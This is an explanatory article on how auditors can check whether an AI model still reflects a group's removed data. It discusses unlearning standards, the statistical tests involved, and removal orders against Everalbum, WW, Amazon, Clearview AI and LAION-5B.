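# Verifying that a trained AI model no longer uses a group's data

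## What does it mean for a model to "use" a group's data?

Regulators and courts sometimes order a company to remove the data of a whole category of people, such as children or the residents of one country, from its AI models. A removal order is a binding demand of this kind, or an equivalent commitment that a company makes to a regulator. The group is the people the order covers, defined by an attribute such as age or residence rather than by a list of names. The provider is the company that trained the model and must comply. The auditor is whoever checks compliance, whether a regulator, a court's expert or an independent assessor.

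An auditor can confirm compliance with a demand only if the demand has a definite meaning. "Stop using this data" has at least four possible meanings because of how companies make models.

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for calculating an output from an input using those numbers. The parameters start out random, so the output is useless at first. During training, a program processes records in batches, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines training in similar terms, as finding the parameters that minimise error on a finite set of data. A record affects the model only through the adjustments made during training, so if the provider later erases the record, the parameters do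 not change.

Suppose a company trained its voice assistant's speech model on 100 million recordings from customers' homes, 2 million of them from children under 13, and a regulator orders it to remove the children's recordings. Deleting those 2 million files from its servers would not change the model. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, point out that a deleted record's information stays embedded in the model's parameters. Someone who can only send the model queries can often recover that information, for instance through membership inference, a statistical test that guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data (a member) or not (a non-member).

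### Four things an order can ask for

The order to the voice-assistant company could mean any of the following:

1. The stored copies are gone, backups included.
2. The recordings are absent from the data that trained the current model.
3. The model behaves as if the recordings had been absent. This is the retraining standard: the model should be like one that the company trained from scratch on the other 98 million recordings.
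4. The model no longer outputs the recordings, so nobody can get it to repeat what a child said.

A company can meet one of these and miss another, as some plausible responses to the order show.

| What the company does | Copies gone | Absent from training data | Retraining standard | No output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the files and keeps the old model | yes | no | no | not assured |
| Retrains from scratch on the other 98 million, overlooks a backup | no | yes | yes | not assured |
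| Puts a filter on the old model that blocks children's phrases | no | no | no | yes, while the filter works |
| Deletes the files, then trains the old model further on adults only | yes | arguable | no | not assured |
| Deletes the files and alters the old model until it matches a retrained one | yes | no | yes | not assured |

The "arguable" entry is the kind lawyers will dispute. The company's latest training run used no children's voices, but it started from parameters that children's voices had already shaped. If an order covers only "the training data," a provider could claim in good faith that it has complied.

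Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish removing data from suppressing outputs. Suppressing outputs, as a filter does, leaves the information in the parameters, where it can still affect what the model produces. Researchers often call both unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for changes to a trained model that bring it to the retraining standard, exactly or approximately, and usually without full retraining. They argue that the looser usage has made scoring unreliable. Many evaluations count a model as having forgotten the removed data if it fails to answer questions about it correctly. A model that refuses every such question gets a perfect score, although a retrained model would have got some of the answers partly right.

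A model trained without a group's records can still get them partly right because models generalise, which is why "not assured" appears so often in the last column of the table. Bogen and colleagues note that a model that has seen many other phone numbers may produce a particular one even if the provider retrained it without any record containing that number. They also discuss CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw him, though he appeared in its training data only in personal photographs. In the voice assistant's case, many adults ask for the same songs as children, so a model that never heard a child will still correctly transcribe "play the dinosaur song" from a seven-year-old. An auditor who observes this has not shown that the model uses children's recordings. Triantafillou and colleagues write that removal should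 take away only the additional knowledge the model has because it trained on the records.

### Exact and approximate removal

The retraining standard needs a more precise definition before anyone can test it, because training involves chance. The starting parameters are random, and the order of the records usually is too. Two runs on the same 98 million recordings would therefore give slightly different models. The auditor can only compare against a distribution, meaning the spread of models that retraining might have produced, rather than a single correct model.

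Exact unlearning means that the company's procedure yields the same distribution of models as retraining from scratch without the data. For neural networks, which underlie modern speech and language systems, this takes a lot of computation. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the report on a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, identifies full or partial retraining as the only known way to do it. Partial retraining requires planning ahead. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the provider splits its data into separate shards, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. When one customer asks for deletion, the provider retrains only the model whose shard held that customer's data. This suits individuals much better than groups. If the provider used a hundred shards, two million children's recordings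 would be spread across all of them, and it would have to retrain every model unless it had sorted its customers by age beforehand.

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference between the two distributions. The usual way to say how small comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about the data that went into it. Write U for the model that comes out of the unlearning procedure, R for the model that comes out of retraining, and S for any set of possible models. The procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every S,

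Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

The top line means that the probability that the unlearned model is in the set S is at most e to the power epsilon, times the probability that the retrained model is in S, plus delta. The bottom line is the same with the two models swapped. The constant e is about 2.718.

Any test an auditor might run corresponds to a choice of S, the set of models the test would flag, so the inequality limits what any test can achieve. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, then e^ε is about 1.105, and a test that flags 5% of retrained models can flag at most about 5.5% of unlearned ones. If ε is 1, that limit rises to about 13.6%. A nonzero δ raises the limit by the same amount for every test, so it is harmless only if it is tiny.

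For most practical methods, nobody knows the values of ε and δ. Sarmasarkar and colleagues found a way to estimate a lower bound on ε. They repeatedly trained a model with a random half of some candidate batches included in the data, ran the unlearning method on that half, and then tried to guess from the finished model which batches had been included. After perfect unlearning, the guesses would be no better than chance, and the further they beat chance, the larger ε must be. The researchers tested methods on an image dataset and on Shakespeare's text. Methods with a mathematical proof gave very small lower bounds, while popular methods without one, such as further training on the remaining data, often gave bounds above 50 or 60. An ε of 50 permits a ratio of about 5 followed by 21 zeros, which is effectively no guarantee. The audit can refute a claim of removal, but a small bound shows only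 that these guesses did little better than chance. The audit also requires rerunning the training, which an outsider normally cannot do.

All these definitions take a precise list of records as given, which is a problem for groups because the list may be incomplete. Suppose the company identifies only 1.5 million of the 2 million children's recordings and retrains without those. Its model meets the retraining standard for the listed recordings, but it is still trained on the other half a million. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish removing the influence of listed records from removing the influence of the whole class that the records exemplify, and the two are the same only when the list is complete. The residual share is the fraction of the group's records still in the training data after a claimed removal, which is 25% in this example.

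### What a passed test is worth

Auditors who test a model use the vocabulary of hypothesis testing. They start with a null hypothesis, which they assume is true until the evidence makes that hard to maintain. They compute a score from the model and reject the null hypothesis if a score like that would be rare when the hypothesis is true.

*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020) tests the null hypothesis that the provider deleted the data against the alternative that it did not. The test's false positive rate is how often it flags data that the provider did not use, and so accuses an honest provider. Its power is how often it flags data that the provider did use. For a given amount of evidence, lowering the false positive rate also lowers the power, so testers conventionally fix a tolerable false positive rate in advance, often 5%, and then maximize power.

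Suppose the voice-assistant company faces a test with a 5% false positive rate and 30% power. If ten companies had all kept the children's recordings, the test would flag about three of them. The other seven would pass, and their results would look the same as those of a company that had complied. Failing to reject the hypothesis that the data were not used therefore does not establish that it is true, because the test may have been too weak to detect the use.

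The field often makes the well-known statistical mistake of treating a failure to detect a difference as evidence that there is none. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark in which models learn facts about invented people and must then forget some of them, tests whether the unlearned model's results differ from those of a model that never trained on the removed facts. It scores forgetting with the test's p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets of results came from the same distribution. *TOFU* counts a high p-value, where the test cannot tell the models apart, as strong forgetting.

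*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) observes that this score "measures detectability rather than magnitude". Every method in its comparison scored worse when the set of removed questions grew from 40 to 200. Part of that drop comes from the test itself, which looks at the largest gap between the two models' cumulative score curves. At the usual 5% level, a gap of about 30 percentage points still passes with 40 answers from each model, but the limit falls to about 14 points with 200 answers each. A researcher can therefore make a method appear to forget better by asking fewer questions.

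*Nullify* (2026) reports p-values of 0.96 and 0.58 and interprets them as showing that the altered model is indistinguishable from a retrained one. The method steers the model's internal signals while it answers, without further training, so the model keeps the parameters that the removed records shaped. Yoon and colleagues would class such run-time interventions as filters.

A test can also be too sensitive. If the company retrains from scratch without the children's data but changes a training setting, it has fully complied with the order. Yet *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) shows that a sensitive test will reject the hypothesis that the company's model matches the auditor's own retrained copy, because the settings differ. The paper proposes a more lenient null hypothesis, under which unlearning counts as effective if the model is close to the retrained one relative to its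 distance from the original. This protects honest providers better, but it still presumes that the removal worked.

### Starting from "some remain"

The auditor can also start from the opposite null hypothesis, that the residual share exceeds a stated limit, such as 1%. The provider then passes only if the evidence is strong enough to reject that hypothesis. A test must take this form for a pass to confirm compliance.

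People who clean up radioactive sites have an established method for making this choice. EPA's *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026) has planners pick between two scenarios and set both error rates when they plan the survey. Scenario A assumes that the site fails the release criteria until measurements show otherwise, and Scenario B assumes that it meets them. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Review of Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual, Revision 2* (2022) agreed with recommending Scenario B only where Scenario A is infeasible, which happens when the permitted level is close to zero. Surveyors who use Scenario B must also do a power analysis afterwards to show that the survey could have detected a site that should have failed.

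An order to remove "all" of a group's data sets the permitted level at zero, and no amount of sampling can rule out that one recording in 100 million remains. An order without a stated limit therefore pushes the auditor into Scenario B, where a pass is strong evidence only if the test has high power. An order that tolerates, say, a 1% residual share makes Scenario A possible. In that scenario, the auditor caps at 5% the chance of clearing a company that kept too much, but an honest company can fail simply because the auditor took too few samples.

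The number of samples follows from a short calculation. Suppose the auditor draws n recordings at random from the training data, checks each one, and finds no child. Let p be the true fraction of children's recordings in the data. One draw misses with probability 1 − p, and all n draws miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants the largest p that could still have given this clean result with a probability of at least 5%, so set

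(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the upper 95% limit on the true rate after zero hits. Three thousand clean draws leave room for 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, pressed the rule on surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, and said that it holds for n above 30. They took it from the statistician Hanley, whose 1983 paper had the title *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

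A limit of 0.1% of the whole dataset would still allow about 100,000 recordings in the voice assistant's case, or 5% of what the children originally contributed. To rule out that more than 1% of the children's recordings remain, which is 20,000 recordings or 0.02% of the dataset, the auditor would need 15,000 clean draws. If the company still has an index of the 2 million children's recordings, the auditor can instead draw from the index and check whether each recording is in the training data, which takes only 300 clean draws. But a company that has obeyed an order to destroy every trace of the recordings may have destroyed the index too.

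The 3/n bound also assumes that the auditor recognises every child's recording drawn. If the auditor catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The draws must also come from the dataset that trained the model. The company supplies the dataset, and the auditor cannot prove from the model's parameters alone that it is the right one.

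## Which groups have removal orders covered, and what proof was accepted?

Regulators have mostly avoided the problem of proving which dataset trained a model by not asking for proof. They order deletion, then rely on the company's written statement that it complied. The strongest proof in the public cases is a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, which makes it a crime to lie knowingly.

The best-documented cases come from the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, publishes its orders. The orders below are all settlements, in which the company agrees to terms without admitting or denying wrongdoing and can face penalties if it later breaks them. The table includes OkCupid's settlement, which required no deletion, because news reports have given conflicting accounts of it.

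| Company | Whose data | What had to go | Deadline | Proof demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, photo storage app (2021) | Users who had deactivated their accounts; for models, all users | Photos, face data and models | 30 days for photos, 90 for the rest | Sworn statement for each deletion, sworn report after a year |
| WW and Kurbo, weight-management app (2022) | Children under 13 | Personal data and models | 30 days for data, 90 for models | Sworn statement |
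| Amazon, Alexa voice assistant (2023) | Children whose profiles nobody had used for 18 months | Personal data only | 90 days after Amazon finds the profile | Yearly certificate from a vice president, sworn report after a year |
| Apitor, robot toys (2025) | Users of its Android app, and their parents | Personal data only | 60 days | Sworn statement with counts of users |
| OkCupid, dating app (2026) | Nobody's | Nothing | None | Sworn report on whether its privacy promises are true |

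### Destroying the whole model

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum set different deletion duties for different groups of people. Everalbum had to destroy the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It also had to destroy the face embeddings of every user who had not expressly agreed to them. A face embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a picture of a face to compare it with other faces. Everalbum also had to destroy all "affected work product", which the FTC defined as any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from users of its app, Ever. Biometric information included ordinary pictures of a person's face.

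Everalbum had to destroy any model it had developed using an Ever user's face, whether or not that user had closed their account or given consent. Because the models were to be destroyed, the FTC did not have to work out how they would have behaved without the data, which the retraining standard would require. An auditor would still want to know whether copies survive and whether any model the company uses today was derived from a destroyed one.

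The FTC's commissioners voted 4–0 to make the order final in May 2021. The company then renamed itself Paravision, and its chief executive signed the one-year compliance report in May 2022. In the report's only sentence on deletion, Paravision confirmed that it had submitted its earlier sworn statements on time. It did not list the models it had destroyed, explain how its staff had searched for copies, or mention any test or outside check. It did attach roughly thirty signed receipts to show that staff had been given the order.

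The public can read this report only because the World Privacy Forum asked the FTC to publish it. The FTC normally leaves people to request such reports under the freedom of information law. The group's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* (2021) quotes a letter in which the agency promised to publish this one, with trade secrets removed, because of the group's comment and the public interest in the deletion.

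Paravision also stated that it had not trained the face recognition it sells on information from Ever users. It listed its sources as public datasets, employees who had consented in writing, and images from foreign suppliers whose contracts required them to obtain consent. An auditor with access to the training records could check these claims. The statement does not clearly rule out the case marked "arguable" in the previous section's table, where a company trains an old model further on permitted data. Such a model would count as affected work product because the company developed it partly with Ever photos. Nothing suggests that Paravision did this, but its report describes the training data of its products and not any earlier models they were built from.

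The FTC used the same remedy against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, whose app was meant for children as young as eight. The remedy, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement, requires a company to give up models it built with data it should not have had. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*, this was its first use in a case under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal information online from a child under 13. The FTC announced that the court had approved the settlement on 3 March 2022.

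The law firm Wiley's newsletter article *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) describes the terms for WW and Kurbo. The companies had to destroy affected work product, meaning models developed in whole or in part with information that the Kurbo program had collected from children, and swear that they had done so. They could keep personal information only where they had notified a parent and obtained consent.

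Finding the children was harder than finding closed accounts. Wiley's summary of the FTC's complaint describes two groups of children on the app, those whose parents signed them up and those who first claimed to be 13 or over but later indicated they were younger. A child who gave a false age and never corrected it would not have shown up in either group.

If WW failed to identify a child, that child's stored records would be left behind, but the omission would matter much less for the models. Suppose WW had identified only three-quarters of its under-13 users. It would still have had to destroy every model that had learned from any of those children, which would also have removed the influence of the children it missed. The missing quarter would matter only for a model trained on them and on none of the others. Under an order to retrain, as the previous section showed, the missed children's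 data could stay in the training set and influence the new model.

### Deleting the records and keeping the model

Amazon's Alexa resembles the imaginary voice assistant in the previous section, but the FTC asked for much less than removing every child's recordings. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), Amazon paid $25 million and had six months to set up a process for finding inactive child profiles. It must delete the child's personal information within 90 days of finding such a profile, unless a parent asks to keep the information or the child starts using the profile again. According to Fox Business' *Amazon agrees to $25M settlement over Alexa unlawfully storing children's voice recordings*, a federal court has since entered the order.

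The FTC could have included models, because it defined "data product" broadly enough to cover any model developed with a child's information. But it used the definition only to bar Amazon from creating or improving data products with information it has already deleted, and it expressly allowed Amazon to keep using data products made before the deletion. Amazon could therefore comply fully by deleting the files and keeping the old model, as in the first row of the previous section's table.

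The timing makes this exception larger than it may seem. If a child stops talking to Alexa today, Amazon may keep the recordings for about 21 months, which covers 18 months of silence and up to 90 days after it identifies the profile. COPPA limits the reasons a company may keep a child's information that long, but the order itself does not stop Amazon from training on the recordings in the meantime. A model trained then can stay in service after the recordings are deleted.

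It would also be hard to prove a violation by testing a model. If an auditor ran a membership inference test on a new Alexa speech model and found strong signs of a child's deleted recordings, Amazon might have broken the order by training on a leftover copy. Or it might have built the new model from an older one that it was allowed to keep, in which case the recordings' influence would have carried over lawfully. The auditor would need the training records to tell which had happened.

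Amazon must send the FTC a certificate, instead of a test result, every year for ten years. In it, a vice president responsible for Alexa confirms that the company has met the order's requirements and is "not aware of any material noncompliance" that it has not corrected or disclosed. The vice president may rely on what managers and subject experts know. Amazon must also test some of its safeguards at least once a year, but that duty covers location data, and Amazon does the testing itself.

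Apitor's case was also about location data. The FTC accused the toy maker of collecting and disclosing children's locations without telling parents or getting their consent. The FTC's *[Proposed] Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) covers everyone who used the Android app, plus their parents. This includes some adults and teenagers, but nobody has to work out a user's age. An auditor can usually determine from the company's own database whether a record came from the Android app.

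Apitor's duty to delete does not mention models, and the definition of deletion would fit them badly. Apitor must remove information so that it is not kept "in retrievable form" and nobody can retrieve it in the normal course of business. A file on a server fails that test, but a provider could argue that a trained model passes because employees don't look up customer records in its parameters, even if a researcher could extract a record by getting the model to output it nearly word for word.

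Apitor's sworn statement must include the number of users for whom the company notified a parent, obtained consent, was refused or got no answer, and must explain any information the company kept. The Everalbum and Amazon orders don't require these counts, which make a company's statement easier to check. For example, if Apitor reported 10,000 users and an app store showed 200,000 downloads, the regulator would have a reason to ask questions.

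### The OkCupid photos and the retreat from deletion

In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave users' photos and demographic data to Clarifai, an AI company, which used them to train facial-recognition models. The FTC did not make anyone delete those models, although news reports in 2026 appeared to conflict on this point. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed on 30 March, forbids OkCupid's owner and Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they handle personal information. It does not require them to delete data or models, and Clarifai is not a party to it.

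No regulator had ordered Clarifai to delete the OKCupid data or the models trained on it, but the company says it deleted both. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) describes a document in which Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, including 3 million photos. On 16 April, it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data, according to her office. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. The public evidence that the models are gone is therefore the company's own statement to Trahan's office.

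On the day the FTC announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference that people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) contrasts this with the years under the previous chair, Lina Khan, when settlements often required deletion. It also cites a $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney that did not require deletion. The law firm Venable notes in *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) that OkCupid also has no continuing duty to run a compliance programme, although many earlier privacy settlements imposed one.

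The FTC has not retreated completely. Meador said that all options were still on the table, and the Apitor order, with its 60-day deletion deadline, came in September 2025, under the present chair, Andrew Ferguson. Courts can also stop the agency from undoing earlier orders. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in September to approve a deal that would have cancelled an earlier consent decree between the FTC and TikTok. Still, none of the FTC settlements after WW and Kurbo described here required a company to destroy a model.

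### Commitments in Europe and an order in South Korea

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies for the European Union because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In August 2024 it took the social network X to the High Court for using European users' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and made that undertaking permanent in September. The group was defined by residence, and the undertaking covered X's use of the posts but not models already trained on them.

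In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely customers were to have insufficient funds. Alipay had built it using data on about 40 million users, which the payment service Kakao Pay had passed on without the users' consent. As with Everalbum, the order covered the whole model, so nobody had to separate one customer's influence from another's.

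Ireland's Data Protection Commission has since relied on persuasion before training starts. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) covers the regulator's supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. It describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which the regulator tries to influence a product's design before the company processes any personal data. At that stage the regulator is usually judging a plan, because the model has not been trained yet.

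The latest commitments obtained by the Data Protection Commission concern private messages. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can now connect to email and messaging accounts, and several companies had planned to train models on what their agents found there. In *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, the regulator announced that these companies had promised not to. It did not name them. It undertook to "work to ensure that these commitments are upheld" and threatened further action if necessary, but did not report having checked any model. Several companies also made promises about not training on the most sensitive kinds of data, such as health information. The UK's regulator likewise obtained commitments from ten model developers in October 2026.

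The group covered by the promise about messages is unusually hard to list because it includes everyone who ever wrote to a person with a connected account. Many of these people have no relationship with the AI company and do not know that an agent read their message. But a promise made before training is easier to test than an order made afterwards. A regulator could set up accounts now, fill them with messages containing random, traceable text (planted records), and look for that text in later models.

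### What a sworn statement can establish

Sworn statements are useful because they put a named person at risk of prosecution and give the regulator a simple case if a former employee or a leaked document later contradicts them. But they are a weak test of whether the data are gone, because they record what the signer believes. A manager who does not know about a forgotten backup will swear in good faith that the company deleted everything, so the statement has almost no power, in the previous section's sense, against an honest mistake. This weakness is explicit in the wording of Amazon's certificate, where the vice president vouches only for what the company is aware of.

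The FTC can also check compliance itself. Under the Everalbum order, FTC staff can demand more sworn reports and inspect records on ten days' notice, interview employees who agree to it, and pose as customers. The FTC has similar powers over Amazon, with thirty days' notice for documents. An investigator posing as a customer could query a commercial model, which is all the access some statistical tests need. The company's records could show which data it had used.

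There appears to be no public case of a regulator or court running a statistical test on a model to check that a removal order was followed. None of the deletion terms described here requires such a test, or requires an outside assessor to confirm the deletion.

The remedies explain part of this. When a regulator orders a company to destroy a model, as in the Everalbum, WW and Alipay cases, a company that complies has no model left to test, except for any successors. When it orders the company to delete only the records, as with Amazon and Apitor, the data's influence on existing models is not a violation, so testing for that influence would not show whether the company complied. None of these regulators ordered a company to keep a model and remove a group's influence from it. Statistical tests would be most useful for that kind of order, which unlearning methods are meant to satisfy.

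These cases were also easier than many future ones will be, because the company's own records usually showed who was in the group. Everalbum knew which accounts had closed, and Apitor knew who had used its Android app. Amazon's duty to delete inactive profiles covers only profiles that were set up for a child and that Amazon knows belong to a child. It doesn't cover a child who talks to the speaker through a parent's profile, though the parent can still ask Amazon to delete the recordings. A company that copies its training data from the open web, as the facial-recognition firm Clearview AI did, may have no record of who is a child or where anyone lives.

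## How are a group's records found when nobody recorded who belongs to it?

A removal order about children, or about the residents of one country, describes the group without listing its members, so an auditor cannot check it name by name. Someone has to work out which records fit the description. A provider that copied its pictures and text from the open web has to guess from their content, so it will miss some of the group's records and remove some that belong to other people. An auditor who confirms that the provider deleted the records it identified still does not know how much of the group's data is left.

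### Clearview AI and the people it could not place

Clearview AI, an American company, copies pictures of faces from public websites and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces. It computes a face embedding for each picture. A customer uploads a photo and gets back the pictures with matching embeddings, along with links to the pages they came from. The database held more than three billion images in 2021. By October 2022 it held more than twenty billion, according to CNIL's *Deliberation of the Restricted Committee No. SAN-2022-019* (2022), a decision of the French data protection authority.

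A person can find their own records in Clearview's database because the program searches by face, but no photograph would retrieve the records of everyone who lives in France. The CNIL describes a woman who asked Clearview for her data. The company asked for a photograph and an identity document, and it sent her the search results after seven letters and more than four months.

Regulators in several countries ordered Clearview to delete people's data by location. The resulting dispute is best documented in Canada, where four privacy regulators concluded in February 2021 that Clearview had broken the law and recommended that it delete the images and embeddings of individuals in Canada. The Information & Privacy Commissioner for BC's *Order P21-08* quotes Clearview's reply that it was "simply not possible, merely from photographs" to tell whether people were in Canada when they were photographed,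 or whether they were citizens or residents.

British Columbia's commissioner, Michael McEvoy, had noticed that Clearview's lawyers were telling an Illinois court something different. To avoid an injunction, the company had blocked searches of photos geolocated in Illinois. It had also stopped computing embeddings from images if their metadata pointed to the state, they came from servers with Illinois internet addresses, or their web addresses contained words such as "Chicago". McEvoy asked why it could not do the same for British Columbia. Clearview replied that in Illinois it had relied on "very rough proxies" to make a limited undertaking in good faith.

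McEvoy was not persuaded, writing in December 2021, "This is not a question of cannot but rather will not." He ordered Clearview to make best efforts to stop collecting British Columbians' faces and to delete the ones it had. He expected the company at the very least to match the Illinois safeguards, and gave it six weeks to send written evidence of compliance. Scassa recounts in *Clearview AI and Compliance with Canadian Privacy Laws* that Alberta and Quebec issued similar orders.

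Clearview was right that a face does not reveal an address, but many pictures come with clues about where the person lives, and the company had shown that it could use them. Nobody knows how many faces those clues would identify. A filter for the word "Vancouver" would miss a Vancouver resident whose friend posted the picture on Instagram without a caption. It would also remove people from Vancouver in Washington State. In Illinois, Clearview blocked the old photos from searches but did not delete them while the litigation ran.

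The "best efforts" standard avoids the problem because it applies to the company's conduct, not the result. An auditor could check that Clearview had run a reasonable filter. But the order does not limit the share of the province's faces that may remain, so the company might comply with most of them still in the database.

Clearview argued that the order was too vague to enforce, and lost, in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, decided by the Court of Appeal for British Columbia on 18 February 2026. The company objected that the commissioner had not said the Illinois measures would be enough, and had referred to "individuals" in the province rather than "residents". The judges answered that courts and regulators routinely order best efforts, and that it was reasonable to make Clearview engage with the commissioner and satisfy him about what it could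 do. They also noted that the scraping is "completely indifferent to location". Clearview had suggested that British Columbians were probably a tiny proportion of its database. The court treated this as speculation, and Clearview is badly placed to estimate the proportion if it cannot tell who lives in the province.

In April 2026, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal. By the start of June, both sides had filed their arguments, but the docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) showed no decision.

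Penalties have been larger in Europe. In October 2022 the CNIL fined Clearview €20 million and ordered it to delete its data on people located on French territory, with a further €100,000 for each day of delay after two months. The company filed no defence. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said in a statement that nobody can determine French citizenship from a public photo, and that deleting French residents' data was therefore impossible (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *France*). But the order applied to people on French territory whatever their citizenship, so it covered a Moroccan student in Lyon but not a French banker in New York. The company was objecting to a harder task than the one it had. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI* page lists a further penalty of €5.2 million in May 2023 for insufficient cooperation.

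The Dutch regulator also fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview's chief legal officer called the decision "unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024).

In Britain the argument is still about jurisdiction. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK privacy regulator, fined Clearview about £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents (ICO, 2022). A tribunal held in 2023 that the regulator had no power to do so. A higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025 and would have sent the case back to decide whether the fine and the order were justified (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025), but Clearview appealed again.

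The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three questions before the court: whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in the UK, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign governments takes it outside British law. There appears to be no judgment yet. Clearview argued that a deletion order could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. If the company cannot separate British faces from the rest, it would have to delete every face to be sure of complying, and that would end its business.

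After five years of orders, no regulator appears to have measured what share of any country's faces Clearview removed. The British Columbia order covers only images and embeddings, and does not mention the model that computes the embeddings or whose faces that model was trained on.

### LAION-5B and the children in it

Reviewers can identify children more easily than residents, since a picture usually gives some idea of a person's age. But they can look at only a limited number of pictures. LAION-5B, which the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022, lists 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers download the images to train image generators. Stable Diffusion, one of the most widely used generators, was trained on parts of the list.

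Human Rights Watch reported in June 2024 finding 170 photos of identifiable Brazilian children in LAION-5B, some with the child's name in the caption or the web address. A month later it reported 190 photos of Australian children. In each case it had reviewed fewer than 0.0001% of the entries, or under 5,850 images.

The 170 photos found in the Brazilian sample are a minimum and can't be used to estimate the total, because the sample was evidently not random. If it had been, 170 photos in 5,850 would imply about 170 million in the whole dataset, and Brazil has only about 50 million children. LAION confirmed that the photos were there and promised to remove them, but it also argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking such pictures off the internet. Removing 360 known links doesn't affect the entries that nobody has looked at.

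David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory had searched the same dataset in 2023 for images of child sexual abuse. He shortlisted images using LAION's own scores for unsafe content. He then compared them with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, which are short codes that let a program recognise a picture without anyone viewing it. That December, Thiel reported 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside checks had confirmed 1,008. He considered this a significant undercount, because the fingerprint lists are incomplete and many of the links no longer worked.

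LAION withdrew the dataset within days. It then matched the entries against lists from Stanford and from child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada, removed 2,236 links, and published the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The fingerprints in those lists let LAION check every entry without judging any picture itself. No such list exists for ordinary family photos, so LAION has to rely on someone noticing them.

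The cleaning also did not change models that developers had already trained. Thiel recommended that developers withdraw models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had safeguards against producing abuse images. The company Runway removed its copy of version 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face at about the time Re-LAION-5B appeared, but many people had already downloaded it, and another account posted a copy there.

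### What an imperfect classifier leaves behind

For datasets of this size, the provider has to use a classifier, here a program that labels each record as in the group or not. Suppose a provider has a billion records, and 1% of them come from the group. Its classifier catches 95% of the group's records and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else's. The provider removes every flagged record.

| | Group's records | Other records | Total |
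|---|---|---|---|
| In the original data | 10 million | 990 million | 1 billion |
| Removed | 9.5 million | 9.9 million | 19.4 million |
| Kept | 500,000 | 980.1 million | 980.6 million |

The provider has removed 9.5 million of the group's records and 9.9 million records that the order did not cover. Although the wrong-flag rate is small, it applies to a population 99 times as large as the group. Half a million of the group's records, or 5%, remain, and a model retrained on the kept data would still learn from them.

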